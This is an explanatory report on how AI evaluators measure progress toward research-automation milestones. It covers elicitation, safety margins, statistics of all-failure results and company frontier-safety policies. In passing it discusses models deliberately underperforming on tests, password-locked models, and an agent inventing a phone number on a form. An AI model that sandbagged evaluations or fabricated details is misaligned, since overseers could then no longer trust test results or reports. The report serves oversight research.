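METR also had models design new AI evaluations, which its researchers scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. But the same summary says that newer models such as Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Faisal reports that no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work. These accounts may use different bars, and a design can be competent without METR wanting to use it.

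Work inside companies shows a similar gap. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI found that its models did worse on real tasks from employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original suite. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) extrapolated horizons at 80% success from METR's data that were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's pace. The comparison uses estimated METR horizons and different kinds of tasks, so the exact ratio means little, but the method alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six leading models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on Epoch's own work tasks.

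Extra attempts could help with evaluation design if useful designs are merely rare. Suppose METR's staff had read 30 designs and found none useful. At 95% confidence, the chance of a useful design could still be as high as 9.5% per attempt. At that rate, 20 more attempts would have an 86% chance of producing at least one. However, someone would have to read all 20 to find it, and models that are worse than humans at rating arguments are poorly suited to that task.

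Longer attempts may not help much either if the agent uses the time to refine a poor choice. On PostTrainBench, agents wrote as many as ten versions of a training script but nearly always stuck to supervised fine-tuning. Opus 4.6 tried reinforcement learning on only 3% of its tasks. Mythos 5's mistakes on METR's open-ended task were also in choosing what to pursue, and a larger token budget does not directly correct such mistakes.

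Giving the agent better context is a more promising form of elicitation. METR's staff know which evaluations they have already tried, what failed and what they need next. An agent without this knowledge is like a new contractor, and METR warns that its time horizons describe people with little prior context. Giving outside human researchers the same brief would show how much of the difficulty comes from missing information. If they also produced nothing useful, the agent's failure would be little evidence of a weakness specific to AI judgement.

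Fine-tuning might also help. To check, an evaluator could train a model on some of METR's human-rated arguments and test it on the rest. If a few hundred ratings brought the model up to human level, it probably had much of the ability already. But rating somebody else's argument is still very different from choosing a research direction and finding out months later whether it was right.

The improvement over the past year makes a permanent limit unlikely, but it came from newer models, so it doesn't show that more elicitation would have been enough for the older ones. The gap most likely reflects a real weakness in current models that more tokens alone would not fix. It is unknown how much better context and training could reduce it. A milestone that requires a model to choose its own research questions may therefore remain uncrossed even after models have passed one limited to checkable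 engineering work.

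## Gains made after the test and the margin they call for

A negative finding that is right in March can be out of date by June, because the company's staff keep finding ways to get more out of the same weights. In the earlier notation, X (the set-ups somebody could realistically build) grows over time, and the best available score can rise with it.

### How the same weights come to do more

Better scaffolds are the most obvious cause of gains after a test, and one model can now write them for another. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave strong models 195 sample questions about what people in short scenarios believe or want, and had them build a scaffold for a weaker model. The best scaffold raised GPT-5.4-mini's average accuracy on the full test from 0.49 to 0.91. Most of the gain came from moving work from the weaker model to ordinary code, which handled the reasoning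 steps the model got wrong, sorted the questions by type and forced the answers into the right format. On one of the four benchmarks, the strong models found rules that could generate the answers. Research rarely reduces to such rules, so a near-doubling is too much to expect there, but each new model might write better scaffolds for older ones.

Cheaper tokens have a similar effect, because the same money buys more attempts. In an example from Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference*, a code-writing model that uses about 30 times as much compute for inference matches one trained with ten times as much compute. If token prices fell 30-fold, users could get that improvement without spending more.

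New tools can suddenly remove an obstacle. For example, an agent that had no access to the cluster's job queue in March might get it in May.

Knowledge of how to get more out of a model also spreads. OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020, but researchers did not publish chain-of-thought prompting until January 2022. This method gets a model to reason step by step before it answers, and once it was published, anyone could copy the prompt for free.

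Further tuning changes the weights, but it starts from the model the evaluators cleared and usually costs little, so they have to allow for it in their margin as well.

### Converting an improvement into training compute

It is hard to compare these post-training enhancements, because ten points on a mathematics test and ten points on a knowledge test are different amounts of progress. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put them all into one unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement. Their method has four steps:

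1. Measure the score p of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the score p* of a model trained with the same compute, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model would need to reach p* without the enhancement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Davidson and colleagues used scores from other papers instead of running experiments, so they could often give only a lower bound on the gain. In one case, a model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each mathematics problem, and a fine-tuned copy picked the most promising one. This beat a model with 175 billion parameters that had no such help. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 26 times.

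Elsewhere they assumed that the score rises by a fixed number of points each time compute is multiplied by a given factor. If k times the compute adds Δ points and the enhancement adds δ points, then

compute-equivalent gain = k^(δ/Δ)

For example, training the solution-picker on every step of a solution, not only on the final answer, added 8 points. Using about 200 times the compute had added 20 points, so the 8-point gain was equivalent to multiplying compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

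Most of the enhancements had gains above 5, and some above 20. Fine-tuning for them typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. Many did not raise the cost of running the model, though a few multiplied it by 100 or more. The table shows how much the gain from a single enhancement could vary between tasks.

| Enhancement | Large gain | Small gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) |
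|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (calculator, search and other tools) | Over 20 on factual questions and mathematics | None on translation | 0.1% |
| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks | About 2 on two other tests | None |
| Retrieving similar text from a database | 43 on one text-prediction set | Almost none on two other sets | Under 3.3% |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned science papers | Over 67 on hard mathematics | About 5 on easier tests | 10% |
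| InstructGPT (training on human instructions and ratings) | Over 3,900 on following instructions | None on many language tests | 0.3% |

These figures describe techniques from 2020 to 2023. Companies have since built several of them into their models, so applying those techniques again would not produce the same gains.

Some of the variation is easy to explain, since a calculator helps only with arithmetic. Toolformer's translation result is more surprising, because one of its tools was a translator.

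The formula can also produce very large gains. If 200 times the compute had added only 5 points in the earlier example, the same 8-point improvement would count as a gain of about 4,800. A high figure may therefore mean that extra training does little for that task. For fine-tuning plus majority voting (submitting the most common of many answers), the formula gave a gain of 1.2 million on one mathematics test. Davidson and colleagues call some of these estimates implausible. They also warn that researchers tend to publish the tests on which their method looks best.

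The measure may not work for AI research. A bare language model can't start a training run, however much compute went into training it, so the calculation in step 3 has no answer. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing one agent design with another instead, but they had little data for that.

In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applied the measure to models trained to reason at length before answering. It put the gain at around 10, with estimates between 1 and 100. The gain again varied by task. Reasoning models did much better in mathematics but hardly any better at guessing where a photograph was taken. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about half the gain came from the training and half from the longer thinking. Epoch AI calls the estimates highly uncertain, partly because it had to guess which older model each reasoning model was built on.

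### Forecasting the gains to come

In March 2024, Lifland, Becker and Campos, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, tried to turn such figures into a growth rate. They marked down each gain to what it might be on an "average task" and sorted the enhancements into five categories. Because enhancements overlap, they did not simply multiply the five category totals. They ranked them from largest (C₀) to smallest (C₄) and gave each one less weight than the one before:

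total gain = C₀ × C₁^0.6 × C₂^0.36 × C₃^0.216 × C₄^0.13

By October 2023 the category totals were 169, 161, 45, 44 and 16. Multiplying them gives about 860 million, while the formula gives about 45,000, so the discount matters far more than any single enhancement. Lifland and colleagues chose 0.6 for the discount, largely by judgement. The total grew about tenfold a year with 0.6, fourfold with 0.3 and about 40-fold with 0.8.

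They asked readers not to take the tenfold figure too seriously. It includes growth in the compute used for enhancements, and gains on one fixed model must run out eventually. They argued that no enhancement would make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming. They recommended that future work forecast test scores directly.

For a trigger, gains need to be measured in hours of work or success rates, because companies and governments will probably state a research milestone in those terms. A tenfold compute-equivalent gain does not mean a tenfold increase in time horizon. If ten times the training compute would only double a model's horizon, an enhancement worth ten times the compute would also only double it.

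### The margin rule

In the same month, METR proposed adding a safety margin to test results to cover improvements the developer makes before the next round of tests and what outsiders might do with stolen weights. The size of the margin depends on the decision at hand. METR notes that a company planning to publish a model's weights has to consider how others might fine-tune it further.

The idea can be written as a rule with three quantities. S is the level measured in the test, G is the factor by which it could grow before the next test, and T is the milestone. The milestone counts as uncrossed until the next test only if

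S × G < T

Suppose a model has a measured horizon of 10 hours, the milestone is 40 hours and the next test is a year away. If the expected gain over that year is threefold, the model could reach 30 hours, and the negative finding holds until the next test. If the expected gain is sevenfold, the model could reach 70 hours, so the evaluators can't call the milestone uncrossed for the whole year, even though the model fell well short of it in the test. The cutoff is a fourfold gain, which is the milestone divided by the measured horizon. A sevenfold gain is plausible, since a larger token budget alone increased AISI's cyber horizon by that factor.

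If the model is tested every six months instead of every year, and gains compound at a steady rate, a sevenfold yearly gain becomes a gain of √7, or about 2.6, between tests. The model could then reach 26 hours by the next test, so the negative finding holds. But if it measures 26 hours at that test, another six months would take it to 70 hours, and the trigger fires. Testing twice a year lets the company continue for six more months while the evaluators keep track of the model's capabilities, though it does not slow the gains.

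The rule can also be turned around to find the highest measured horizon that still counts as uncrossed, which is T divided by G. For the 40-hour milestone:

| Time between tests | Gain of 3 a year | Gain of 7 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 13.3 hours | 5.7 hours |
| 6 months | 23.1 hours | 15.1 hours |
| 3 months | 30.4 hours | 24.6 hours |

Practical constraints limit how short the interval can be. METR says one time-horizon evaluation involves about 1,000 runs and typically takes at least one to two weeks. Shorter intervals also move the trigger closer to the milestone, where tests may be less reliable. METR's May 2026 suite was unreliable for time horizons above 16 hours, which rules out three of the six thresholds in the table.

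Frequent testing helps little if the tests can't detect the ability. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models a case in which tests become much less sensitive above a certain level, perhaps because evaluators could not afford to build new ones. In the worse of its two scenarios, evaluators had a 40% chance of missing the crossing altogether.

Gains also don't have to arrive steadily. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei says that AI companies regularly find improvements equivalent to about 1.2 times the compute, sometimes 2 times and occasionally 10 times. He is describing algorithmic advances in general, but scaffolds could improve just as unevenly. If the whole sevenfold gain came from one new scaffold a month after the test, the model would immediately pass 40 hours. Retesting after six months would reveal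 this five months late, and retesting after a year would reveal it 11 months late.

### The rule in use

METR made a calculation of this kind in November 2025 for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had a measured horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes (95% confidence interval 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes). METR resampled its data to get a range of starting horizons and growth rates, projected each one six months ahead, and took the 97.5th percentile of the results. This gave 13 hours 25 minutes, about five times the measured horizon.

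METR thought most reasonable versions of the calculation would stay below 20 hours. It judged even 20 hours too low for AI to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, which would probably require AI to do nearly all the engineering with little supervision.

Unlike the invented case, this calculation allowed for error in S. The top of METR's confidence interval was about 2.2 times its central estimate. If the 10-hour measurement were equally uncertain, the true horizon could be nearly 22 hours, and even a threefold gain would take the model past 40 hours. Evaluators who put only their best estimate into the rule leave less of the margin for gains made after the test, because part of it has to cover measurement error.

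METR's projection also covered new models that OpenAI might develop, so its growth rate is too high for one model with fixed weights. That rate is the better choice if the trigger applies to whatever models the company has, because a company that finishes a stronger model won't keep using the old one for its research. METR could not rule out a sudden break in the trend, and it relied on OpenAI's assurance that the company had shared any techniques known to improve performance drastically.

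### Why G is hard to estimate

Evaluators have to estimate G from past models, and the past rate can go out of date quickly. METR (2026) found that the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or roughly 3.3-fold a year. Using METR's newer estimates, *METR Time Horizons* put the pace at tenfold a year. With yearly tests, a 10-hour horizon would grow to 33 hours before the next test at the older rate and 100 hours at the newer one, so switching to the newer rate would be enough to set off a 40-hour trigger. With six-monthly tests, it would grow to 18 or 32 hours, both below the trigger. Short intervals give an error in the growth rate less time to compound, which may be the best argument for them.

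*METR Time Horizons* also predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. In November 2026, the reported pace was still about tenfold a year.

Studying the model itself may not help much either. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) examined 18 runs in which various groups had further trained two small mathematics models, and tested whether anyone could have predicted which problems each model would improve on. Signals such as how often the model already solved a problem captured only a minority of what was predictable, and the results of other training runs were a better guide. If this holds for research tasks, evaluators would learn more about G from a trial round of fine-tuning than from the original model's scores.

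Separate gains may not multiply. Davidson and colleagues list six enhancements to AlphaCode, a code-writing system, that together raised its success rate from 6.7% to 12.2%. The rate fell slightly at three of the six steps, and the combined gain was only about 6. Yet Lifland and colleagues found two agent methods with separate gains of about 4 and 400 on a question-answering test and a combined gain of about 1,850, more than their product. METR's combined improvements to GPT-4 in 2024 added only 8 points.

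It is also unclear whether stronger models have more to gain. Davidson and colleagues found that larger models benefited more from several techniques, including chain-of-thought prompting, but Qian and colleagues found that the weaker of their two target models gained more from scaffolds. A value of G taken from last year's models could therefore be too high or too low for newer ones.

Evaluators can choose a high G to be safe, but then the trigger fires early. With yearly tests and an assumed gain of 7, it fires at 5.7 hours, about a seventh of the milestone. If the true gain turned out to be 3, the model would have reached only 17 hours by the end of the year, and the company would have responded to a false alarm.

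Davidson and colleagues suggest that a developer could use a smaller margin if it monitored how people use and modify its model and intervened when an enhancement looked dangerous. For research automation, the developer would have to monitor its own staff and agents, which it is well placed to do. Publishing the weights removes that option, so G would have to cover every later improvement.

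## When a negative result can be believed

A safety margin covers gains made after the test, but it doesn't help if the evaluators ran the test so badly that the measured score was far too low. To prevent that, METR (2024) wrote guidelines for eliciting a model's abilities. The goal is a score that reflects what a moderate effort could get out of the model, without the evaluators making all of that effort themselves. METR called its advice informed guesswork because it had not yet run a full evaluation this way. METR's *Resources* estimates that a small, experienced team could do the work within a month.

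### Tuning, testing and reading the transcripts

The procedure uses two sets of tasks. Evaluators experiment freely on the development tasks and save the test tasks for the end.

1. Give the model basic fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools, and put it in the best scaffold available.
2. Run it on the development tasks and read the transcripts to find out why it failed.
3. Fix the main causes and run it again. Repeat until no easily fixed failures remain and the evaluators have dealt with every major type of failure, or at least with the top five if new types keep appearing.
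4. Run the model on the test tasks and read every run that fell short of full marks.
5. Fix the easily fixed failures here too, then rerun the task, continue from where it broke, or count it as a success.
6. Leave the remaining failures as failures.

Much depends on how the evaluators sort the failures. METR has three categories, shown here with examples from the arithmetic question.

| Failure | Example | Treatment on the test tasks |
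|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The scaffold cuts off half of the instructions | Fix it, or count the run as a success |
| Real | The model misunderstands why a training run went wrong | Leave it as a failure |
| Tradeoff | The model checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or try to fix it on the development tasks and accept what remains |

A model's error counts as spurious if an attentive person with no expertise could spot and correct it, and if it keeps recurring in the same direction. For example, always underestimating how many tokens it needs is a spurious error, while guessing too high on some tasks and too low on others is a real one.

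Evaluators can still misjudge which failures are spurious. They overestimate the model if they dismiss a real failure, and underestimate it if they count a spurious one. Some weaknesses also never appear in a transcript as a particular failure. For example, a technique that improved the model's reasoning generally would raise its score, but evaluators couldn't tell from the transcripts that it was missing.

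Evaluators can also run out of time. METR had about ten days with OpenAI's o1 models. At the end, many of the failures still looked fixable, and small changes to the scaffold had raised the score substantially, so METR could not confidently put an upper bound on what the models could do.

A company that wants a negative finding can get one just by putting little effort into elicitation. METR points out that developers usually train models as assistants, which do badly at long autonomous tasks until somebody elicits them properly. METR therefore suggests that an outsider read the test transcripts and check the reason given for each failure. If discarding and rerunning runs has lowered the total score, METR treats that as evidence of gaming.

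Evaluators can test the elicitation procedure by applying it to a password-locked model, whose hidden ability they already know. If the procedure works, the lock should make no difference to the score. They can also check how results vary with task length. METR gives the example of a model that completes 70% of tasks lasting four to 15 minutes and 20% of tasks lasting more than 64 hours. A model that can do month-long work should rarely fail at ten-minute work, so METR would not trust the overall score.

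### Why the test tasks must stay unseen

Suppose evaluators try 20 scaffolds on 25 development tasks, and the model's true success rate is 40% with every scaffold. Chance alone gives each measured score a standard deviation of about 10 points, so the best of the 20 will score about 58% on average. On new tasks, that same scaffold will average 40%.

That error would cause a false alarm, but tuning too closely to the development tasks can also hide ability. A scaffold full of special rules for those tasks may do worse on other tasks than a plain scaffold would. If the development score is much higher than the test score, METR recommends also trying an agent less closely fitted to the development tasks.

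Evaluators may fix spurious failures on the test tasks because such a fix would help on almost any task. Repairing a broken job queue, for example, gives the model no information about the research question. But training the model on the concept that a test task depends on would teach it the answer.

### When to stop trying

METR considers elicitation sufficient if another team could not quickly and predictably improve the score. Evaluators can look for several signs of this, though each can mislead them.

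One sign is a capability curve that has flattened. McFadyen and colleagues measure the slope over the last doubling of the token budget:

g = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀ 2

Remaining growth is measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and it counts as weak below 1. A rise from 40% to 41% over the last doubling works out to 3.3, so that curve still counts as rising. By this measure, all six models tested on TerminalBench were still improving at 10 million tokens, as were all ten tested on AISI's short hacking tasks at 50 million.

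A curve can flatten for different reasons. In a simulated network attack with 32 steps, the curves for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview both levelled off. Sonnet 4.5 had apparently reached its limit, while Mythos Preview was already completing a large share of the steps. A time limit or a missing tool can also flatten a curve. A model that can't submit jobs to the cluster will fail the arithmetic question whether it has 5 million tokens or 500 million, but its curve may start to rise once somebody connects it to the job queue.

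AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which would be large enough that extra tokens no longer extend a model's reach. McFadyen and colleagues define reach as the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate runs. With a smaller budget, evaluators couldn't tell a weak model from one that ran out of tokens.

A budget that is informative for one model may be too small for its successor. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving. A definition of reach that requires at least two successes in five runs can also miss rare successes. A model with a 10% chance of solving a task on each run has only an 8% chance of meeting that definition.

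Evaluators can also ask other teams to try to get more out of the model. METR considers it moderately good evidence if a team at an AI company can't get much more in a month, but warns that the team may have missed a simple trick. Suppose each team has a 20% chance of finding the trick. Five teams working independently would all miss it 33% of the time, but if they all work from the same published methods, they could all miss it close to 80% of the time. In 2021, several teams could have wrongly agreed on GPT-3's limits because none of them knew about chain-of-thought prompting.

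METR's protocol also ties the compute budget to the cost of human labour, setting it at no less than twice what a human would cost for the same task. One of RE-Bench's eight-hour problems would therefore get a minimum of about $3,700, enough for 30 agent runs at the price METR paid in 2024. METR reasoned that agents costing much more than this could not compete with people, and that the agents of the time made poor use of larger budgets.

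This yardstick fails when speed matters more than cost. If a project takes $5,000 of human labour and the model needs $50,000, a test capped at $10,000 records a failure, but a company racing to finish its next model might pay the $50,000 to have the result in two days. A later METR review describes an alternative, the expenditure horizon, which is the largest sum at which an agent still does at least as well as a human given the same money. This removes the need to choose a single budget, but the horizon has no finite value once agents beat humans at every level of spending.

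Using several of these signs together helps because they fail for different reasons. For example, more tokens won't make up for a missing tool, but an outside team may notice that it is missing.

### What a run of failures proves

A test on hard research tasks may consist of a handful of runs, all of them failures. As before, a model with success rate p fails all of n independent attempts with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

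p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | too few to use |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 59 | 5% | 5.1% |
| 299 | 1% | 1% |

Ten failures are weaker evidence than they seem, because they don't rule out a true success rate of 26%. At that rate, a company making ten more attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

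The bound also holds only if the attempts are independent. If the same broken software package stops all ten runs, the evaluators have in effect seen one failure. Ten attempts at one question set a bound only for that question and the set-up tested.

The same uncertainty affects flat curves. Each FrontierMath curve from McFadyen and colleagues is based on 60 runs, five for each of 12 problems. One extra success in the second half of the budget would add 1.7 points and give a slope of 5.5, so a curve counts as flat only if no more runs succeed in that half. If 30 runs were still unsolved at the halfway point and none of them succeeded after that, their chance of success over the second half could still be as high as 9.5%, which would add nearly 5 points to the score. AISI acknowledged that the plateaus in its hacking study could shift with larger samples.

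Evaluators who check the results as they go need a further correction. If they stop testing as soon as the confidence interval drops below the milestone, they are more likely to stop when the model has scored low by chance. METR's protocol therefore requires an allowance for early stopping.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, an AISI tool for deciding when to stop repeating a test. It estimates a range for the success rate and stops the test when that range is narrow enough, for example 5 points wide, or has stopped shrinking. In nine trial settings, it would have cut 57% to 97% of planned runs without changing any score by more than 2.2 points out of 100.

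AISI's *Optimal stopping* warns that stopping early is most dangerous when a model rarely succeeds, because a single success may be what the test was meant to find. If the measured success rate is below 1%, the optstop tool multiplies the width of the range by five before checking whether testing can stop. When there are no successes, this requires roughly five times as many runs. Pilditch checked this safeguard separately because the lowest success rate in the nine settings was about 5%, too high to trigger it. The tool also needs the tasks in random order, since several hard tasks at the start would make the model look weak. It can't determine when evaluators should stop looking for a better scaffold.

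### A few long trials instead of many short ones

Few evaluators have the resources for 59 attempts at a week-long project. Kapoor and colleagues propose "open-world evaluations", in which evaluators run a few long, realistic tasks and study the logs closely. They argue that large samples are necessary for measuring average performance, whereas a warning system is meant to detect what an agent can do at its best. With few runs, a person can also step in when a CAPTCHA or a software crash blocks the agent, which would be impractical across hundreds of tasks.

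The App Store trial included two dry runs to find bugs in the set-up. The agent was told that it was being evaluated and could ask a person to handle certain obstacles, because otherwise it might have avoided asking for help. It needed help five times, but only the lost credentials were its own fault. Apple's rules or a scaffold crash caused the other four cases. The agent succeeded, but the logs showed that it had invented a phone number for Apple's review form, which the result alone would not have revealed.

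Kapoor and colleagues accept that this approach has drawbacks. With so few runs, luck can affect the results more than the difference between two agents does, so the trials can't rank models. Other researchers can't repeat them exactly, partly because websites change. Experts have to judge the results, and they may miss things in logs that run to hundreds of millions of tokens. Human help also makes it harder to tell how much the agent did by itself. These drawbacks matter less when an agent succeeds than when it fails, because a failure may be bad luck.

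In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to AI research. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of compute. The agents did all of the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The unpublished papers' original authors reviewed the results and rejected both of the agents' papers. A rerun with a second model and scaffold failed in the same ways.

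Two failures alone would be consistent with a success rate as high as 78%. The logs are better evidence. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, two of the researchers report that the agents proposed impressive directions but quickly dropped them based on poor or synthetic data. When other AI tools reviewed the work and found problems, the agents mostly added caveats. More tokens alone would be unlikely to fix this behavior.

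But both runs ended with more than half of the API budget unspent and hours left. METR lists giving up with plenty of budget left as a spurious failure, so under its guidelines the evaluators would have to fix this and rerun the test. This may be hard to fix, since the researchers had already encouraged the agents to spend the money. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, which may have made them harsher. The study is good evidence that these agents, as tested, could not do the research, but weaker evidence that a better scaffold would not have helped. The researchers call the findings tentative and plan to try scaffold improvements.

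### Stating the assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that regulation should require developers to publish the assumptions behind their test results and justify them to outside experts. They list assumptions about both the tested model and the successors whose abilities evaluators are trying to predict. The table applies their list to a research milestone.

| Assumption | Needed for | How it could fail |
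|---|---|---|
| The evaluators have considered every route to the danger | Tested model and successors | A team of agents automates research that no single agent could |
| A model that fails the test tasks can't do the real work | Tested model and successors | The model gets results by trying thousands of options, without the planning skills tested |
| The evaluators elicited the model's abilities adequately | Tested model and successors | The model lacked a tool, or underperformed on purpose |
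| Certain warning-sign abilities must come first | Successors | A successor can run whole projects but still fails the test chosen as an early warning |
| There is enough time between the warning sign and the danger | Successors | Both appear in the same training run |
| The evaluators track everything that improves models | Successors | Better data improves a model without extra training compute |
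| Their forecasts are accurate | Successors | Too few generations of models exist to check the forecasts |

Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators may be able to justify assuming that elicitation is adequate when the danger is misuse, because evaluators can give themselves more access than an attacker would have. For a model acting autonomously, they say it is currently unclear how anyone could justify that assumption. Many of the other assumptions can't be well justified today either. Barnett and Thiergart would halt development in such cases.

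METR requires less certainty. Its evaluators would declare that they know of no easy way to dramatically improve the model's performance, and that they believe their safety margin is large enough. They would not have to rule out a lucky discovery, since a team that tried 100 strategies might find one that works within a week. Ideally, METR would check both declarations later by having another team try to beat the score and by comparing the predicted gains with the actual ones.

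### What published studies leave out

Readers can't judge any of this if a study doesn't describe its set-up. The *Frontier Lag* audit looked for these details in academic papers that test language models in applied fields such as medicine, law and coding. Of the 3,052 papers it could assess on this point, only 36 (1.2%) disclosed every setting that applied to their model. Of the papers on models that can use tools, 5.6% disclosed tool use, and of the papers on reasoning models, 21% disclosed whether reasoning was switched on. The date of the test was given in 18%. The share of papers with full disclosure rose only from 0.6% in 2023 to 3% in 2026.

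These figures mean that readers usually can't tell whether a failure came from the model or from how it was tested. They don't describe specialist evaluators such as METR or AISI, and missing details don't make a result wrong. The audit proposes a 13-item checklist that covers settings such as the model version, reasoning mode, tools and scaffold. Reports on a research milestone also need the token and accelerator budgets, the number of attempts, any fine-tuning, and the reason for each failure. Kapoor and colleagues would add the full logs and a record of when and why people intervened.

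A complete negative finding for a research milestone could then fit into one paragraph, shown here with invented figures:

Between 2 and 27 March, the evaluators tested whether Model M, with its 1 March weights, had reached the milestone of completing at least half of a set of week-long AI research projects without human help. They tuned three scaffolds on 15 development projects and used the best one for a single attempt at each of 30 unseen projects. M had code execution, web search, access to the company's job queue, 1,000 GPU-hours of fine-tuning on other research tasks, and up to $8,000 per project for tokens and accelerators, twice the cost of a human researcher. Reviewers who did not know who had written each report accepted 24 of 30 from human researchers and none of M's, so M's success rate in this set-up is below 10% with 95% confidence. The evaluators read every transcript, reran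 six projects that a full disk had interrupted, and attributed the 30 final failures to poor experimental design (21) or faulty analysis (9). Doubling the budget on ten projects produced no acceptable report, and two outside teams could not improve M's results on the development projects in four weeks. The finding depends on the test projects representing the company's own research, M not underperforming on purpose, and the company having disclosed any better methods it knows of. Even a threefold gain would leave M below 30%, so the finding stands until 30 June unless the company changes the weights or finds a substantially better scaffold before then.

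## What company policies and laws require

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each have a policy that defines a research automation milestone and commits the company to respond when a model reaches it. None of these policies requires a negative finding as complete as the one about Model M. Anthropic's policy had the most detailed elicitation rules until the company removed them in its February 2026 rewrite.

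OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for AI research. A model reaches the High level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher in 2024 a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches the Critical level if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if for several months it lets OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024. OpenAI would tighten security at the High level, and at the Critical level it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

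Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also has two levels. One applies once the use of a model has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. The other applies when a model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one threshold, which models can cross in two ways. They cross it if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. They also cross it if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice its normal pace, plausibly because of automation, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

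### What these definitions mean for a test

The cost conditions in Anthropic's and Google's policies imply an inference budget, although neither policy states one. Each expert attempt at a RE-Bench problem cost METR about $1,855. On a task of that size, a test of Anthropic's threshold would have to let the model spend up to about $9,300, while a test of Google's could stop near $1,900. OpenAI's definitions have no cost limit, so they don't imply a budget at which evaluators could stop.

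A company has to check a threshold based on the pace of progress by measuring its own progress rather than by giving a model tasks, so a poor scaffold in a test cannot hide the crossing. But observed progress reveals a speed-up only after it has happened. Anthropic partly avoids this delay by also counting progress it expects.

Research can also become heavily automated without its pace increasing. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that a steady or slowing pace would not cross the threshold, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. If progress would otherwise have fallen by half and AI made up the difference, AI could be doing much of the research without crossing the threshold. Anthropic admits that the threshold has been hard to make measurable.

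*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI's fivefold speed-up threshold would be triggered too late, after about three years' worth of progress. That figure assumes that "several months" means about seven, which at five times the normal pace would yield 35 months of progress. Three months would yield 15. The critique also objects that OpenAI never defines a generational improvement, which makes it hard to tell when even this late threshold has been met. The other criterion for the Critical level, a superhuman research scientist, could be triggered sooner, but it depends on tests and therefore on elicitation.

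The table compares the rules for testing.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 | 3.4, July 2026 |
| Elicitation | Best available scaffolds, strongest settings, few refusals; fine-tuning depends on expected access | "Appropriate" scaffolding, inference compute and other aids | No elicitation clause |
| Who decides | Safety Advisory Group recommends, company leaders decide | Internal governance bodies | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
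| Repetition | Before covered deployments, including some internal ones | Before a new model's first external release, then after large gains | Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analyses for much riskier models |
| Margin | Unspecified allowance for uncertainty | Alert thresholds set slightly below the milestone | No stated buffer, but expected progress counts |

OpenAI's wording is the oldest and may soon change. In May, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after a model called Astra came close to the Critical level for hacking. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the existing framework when it placed Astra at the Critical level.

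### Which levers a company must use

OpenAI designs its tests to approximate everything an adversary could get out of a model. It promises to use the highest-capability settings, a version of the model that rarely refuses, and "the best presently-available scaffolds". Its framework does not specify a token budget or number of attempts. If a model might be underperforming on purpose, OpenAI plans to find an elicitation method that overcomes the underperformance or assume a conservatively high score.

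The PostTrainBench results for GPT-5.1 Codex Max showed that the promise about scaffolds matters. But the framework doesn't specify how OpenAI should determine which scaffold is best, or whether the candidates include private scaffolds that its researchers use.

The rule on fine-tuning fits research automation poorly. OpenAI bases the amount of elicitation on the access users will have, and gives fine-tuning as an example for models whose weights it plans to release. OpenAI's own researchers always have the weights, so the same principle would require fine-tuning in every test of research ability. The framework doesn't state this requirement, so a test without fine-tuning could still appear to comply.

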